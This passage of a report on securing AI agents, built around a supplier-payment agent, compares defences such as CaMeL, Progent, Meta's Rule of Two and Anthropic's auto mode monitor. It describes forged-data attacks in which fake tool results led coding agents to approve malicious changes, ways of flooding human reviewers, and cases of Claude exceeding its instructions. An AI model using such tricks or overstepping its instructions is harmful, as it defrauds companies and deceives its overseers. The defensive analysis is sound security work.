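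Less restrictive defences can let agents complete more tasks, but the result depends on the tasks. Progent, which restricts tool calls according to a policy based on the user's request, lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. On a more open-ended set of tasks, it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE, which traces where sensitive arguments came from, reduced the rate only to 43.3% on the same set and let 2.9% of the adaptive attacks through. Some of the researchers who ran this test also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

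A company can also reduce the risk by giving narrower instructions. A fixed attack on undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. It succeeded in 63.9% of cases where the user chose the action but left details such as the amount to outside text, and in 43.3% where the user specified everything. Telling the payment agent to pay invoices that match an order is therefore safer than telling it to deal with whatever arrives in the mailbox.

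*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with a newer model, GPT-5.2, which already resisted nearly all planted instructions. The paper's attacks use forged data instead of instructions. For example, an email might include text laid out like a separate message from a colleague or the result of a check that never took place, and the model mistakes it for a genuine record. With no added defence, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL's two-model design reduced that to 25.0% without any policies. Adding its normal policies reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%, because a software bug removed the labels from some values.

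In strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. A company would need people to do much of the remaining work. The drop in completed tasks might be smaller for a fixed workflow such as supplier payments, where developers can write policies for a few known steps, but neither study tested one.

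CaMeL is also harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), altered pixels and a fake cookie notice both got past the checks the researchers had added.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler design rule comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

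- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

To steal data, an attacker generally needs an agent that can read untrusted text, access sensitive data and take actions. If a task requires all three abilities, Meta says the agent shouldn't run without human approval or another reliable check.

The payment agent has all three properties. It reads email from strangers, looks up orders and bank details, and files payments. The company could remove any one of them, but it would lose something different in each case.

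| Property removed | Change to the payment agent | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from verified, trusted suppliers | Invoices from new suppliers |
| Sensitive access | It works without the order database or supplier file | Any way to check an invoice |
| Power to act | It drafts payments, and a person or a fixed rule releases them | Some speed |

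Only the last change would keep most of the workflow useful. Restricting the senders also wouldn't stop a criminal who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox from sending hostile text.

Meta allows an agent to change properties partway through a session if this breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal data. Text from the web might still mislead the agent, but it could not send the data out.

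Meta's guide illustrates the rule with hypothetical designs and reports no tests of it. It also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that some background processes will be hard to fit to the rule because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Unattended runs often have this problem. The rule also doesn't limit costs, since an agent with no private data and no power to change anything can still read pages endlessly.

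### How often people approve

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can recognize what the company intended and stop an irreversible action in time, as the clerk does in OpenAI's renewal example. Critics doubt that people can do this at the speed and scale of agents. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article on the defence industry, calls the reviewer of a fast agent a rubber stamp and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment. It recommends that people audit the agents' rules instead of each transaction. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the problem of scale at companies that deploy thousands of agents.

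If 1,000 agents each make 50 tool calls a day and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each call, the reviews take about 278 hours a day, or the full working time of 35 people. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. If only irreversible calls needed approval, that rate would leave 400 of the 50,000 calls to review each day, and four people could spend about five minutes on each.

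Claude estimated that 0.8% figure by classifying each call without seeing the rest of the customer's system. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo many changes. An ordinary six-step run of the payment workflow includes one payment, so the share of calls worth reviewing could be much higher there.

People who have to approve every step usually say yes. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They weren't necessarily careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do object when they see a whole proposal, though some of those rejections may have been about the approach rather than safety.

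Many users also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop requesting approval for commands. 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. About 48% of active command-line users had written rules that allowed any command, or allowed programming languages that can run almost anything.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced approval with watching, which can work for someone at a screen but not for the payment workflow that runs overnight with nobody watching.

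### A controlled test of reviewers

To find out how well people review approval requests, Anthropic hired a research vendor to test 1,053 paid professionals in a coding environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Participants knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

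Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have added very little protection for 1,053 interruptions, raising the share blocked to 89.6%.

The study is strong evidence against asking people to approve a long series of commands. It is weaker evidence about a clerk who gets five requests a day and is responsible for the money. The testers worked on somebody else's project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He prefers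 to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Auto mode uses a second model to check actions before they happen. The host gives this model only the user's messages and the tool calls. It removes the agent's own messages and all tool results to keep the agent from persuading the model to approve an action. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent.

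The same design would work poorly for the payment agent. The correct bank account appears in a tool result, which the checking model isn't given, so it couldn't tell a supplier's account from an attacker's. A line of code that compares the payment's account number with the one in the tool result would work better.

### Getting a reviewer to approve the wrong thing

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's limited time. Suppose a clerk must approve every invoice with a changed bank account and needs three minutes to check each one properly. An attacker who sends 200 such invoices creates ten hours of work. The clerk must then either delay genuine payments or hurry, which makes a fraudulent one more likely to get through. At the rates in Anthropic's study, placing the bad request after 50 others would raise its chance of approval from 83% to 95%. Payment clerks may do better than those testers,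 but they would probably also get worse as the requests piled up.

The company can limit the number of pending requests from each sender and give established suppliers a separate queue. If nobody has answered a payment request before the nightly batch, the payment should wait. Otherwise, the attacker can get it through by keeping the clerk busy until then.

A stuck agent can also flood a reviewer with requests by proposing a slightly different action after each refusal. Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total and asks the user to take over. In a run without a user, it ends the process. This limit is sensible, but an outsider who can provoke three refusals in a row could use it to stop legitimate work.

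Reviewers can also approve a bad action because the evidence in front of them is false. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists the abuse of people's trust to get unsafe approvals among the ten main risks that OWASP identified for agents in 2026. The forged-data study demonstrated such an attack on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. An attacker proposed a malicious change to a software project and included in its description a fake tool call for reading the new code, followed by a fake result that showed harmless code. Each agent reviewed the harmless code instead of the real change, concluded that the change was safe, and asked the developer to confirm before accepting it. The reasoning it displayed was based on the forged result, so the developer had little reason to refuse.

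In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, an automatic reviewer allowed 94 of 108 forged-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It gave the right reason for only one of those referrals, so a person who relied on its explanations would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

### Which payment steps need a person

Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk. Reading ordinary data needs only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment may need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions need strong approval. In the payment workflow, this leaves few decisions for a person.

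| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Fetch the email and open the invoice | Runs freely, in a sandbox without network access |
| Look up the order and bank details | Runs freely, with a read-only credential and a cap on lookups |
| Pay an invoice that matches an open order, to the account on file, up to 5,000 euros | A fixed rule in the finance system |
| Pay any other invoice | A person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The agent has no tool for this; a person phones the supplier |
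| Write the final report | The host writes it from the finance system's records |

The finance system should enforce the payment rule itself, because a hijacked agent could skip a check it was supposed to make. OpenAI likewise recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A model that reviews payments can flag odd cases, but OpenAI advises against relying on it alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically.

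If the agent processes 100 emails a day and one in twenty needs approval, the clerk gets five requests. The clerk could spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than an hour.

The information shown to the clerk matters as much as the number of requests. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, since a familiar tool name reveals little. For a payment, the host should display the account on file next to the account on the invoice, the ordered amount next to the billed amount, and the supplier's recent payments. The host needs to get these facts directly from the finance system and the order database. It should also state which rule triggered the review. The clerk should be able to open the original email, but the agent's summary should never count as proof that a check was done.

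### Harmless actions that add up

Approval rules that check each action separately can miss an attack in which each action looks normal. Suppose a dishonest supplier has a large open order and sends 40 invoices for 450 euros each, many of them for goods it never delivered. Every payment refers to a real order, goes to the account on file and falls far below the approval threshold of 5,000 euros. The agent pays all 40 invoices, a total of 18,000 euros, without a person reviewing any of them. Lowering the threshold to 400 euros would send these invoices to the clerk, along with many honest ones.

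CaMeL has a related weakness, because its policies examine one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extended it by checking the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. Their software turns the plan into a map of every path it could take, then tests rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. A rule for the payment workflow could be

A[¬pay U check]

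where A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The agent may not pay until it has checked the bank details, and every path must eventually include the check. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. This costs less than discovering the problem halfway through a run, after the company has already paid for the earlier steps.

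The method can reject safe plans because it treats every loop as if it might stop or continue after any pass. It also checks only one plan at a time. If the 40 invoices arrive in separate emails and each starts its own run, all 40 plans are correct. The finance system has to add up payments across runs, compare them with the goods received and require a person's approval once a supplier's weekly total passes a limit. The clerk then needs to see a list of the 40 payments, because the latest one alone would look normal.

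### Official rules and company guidance

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems, and that overseers understand the danger of automation bias. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary supplier payments. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties beyond their original start date of August 2026, so a company with a high-risk system has to check which date applies.

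The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an initiative to develop standards for AI agents. OpenAI's August 2026 guide cites this initiative, older government guidance on verifying every access request, and a proposal for how agents should prove their identity and authority. The proposal was still an unofficial draft, not an internet standard.

OpenAI tells businesses to require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can't change their own logic unless someone republishes them, and administrators can disable an agent at any time. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so most actions in those sessions no longer need human approval. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.
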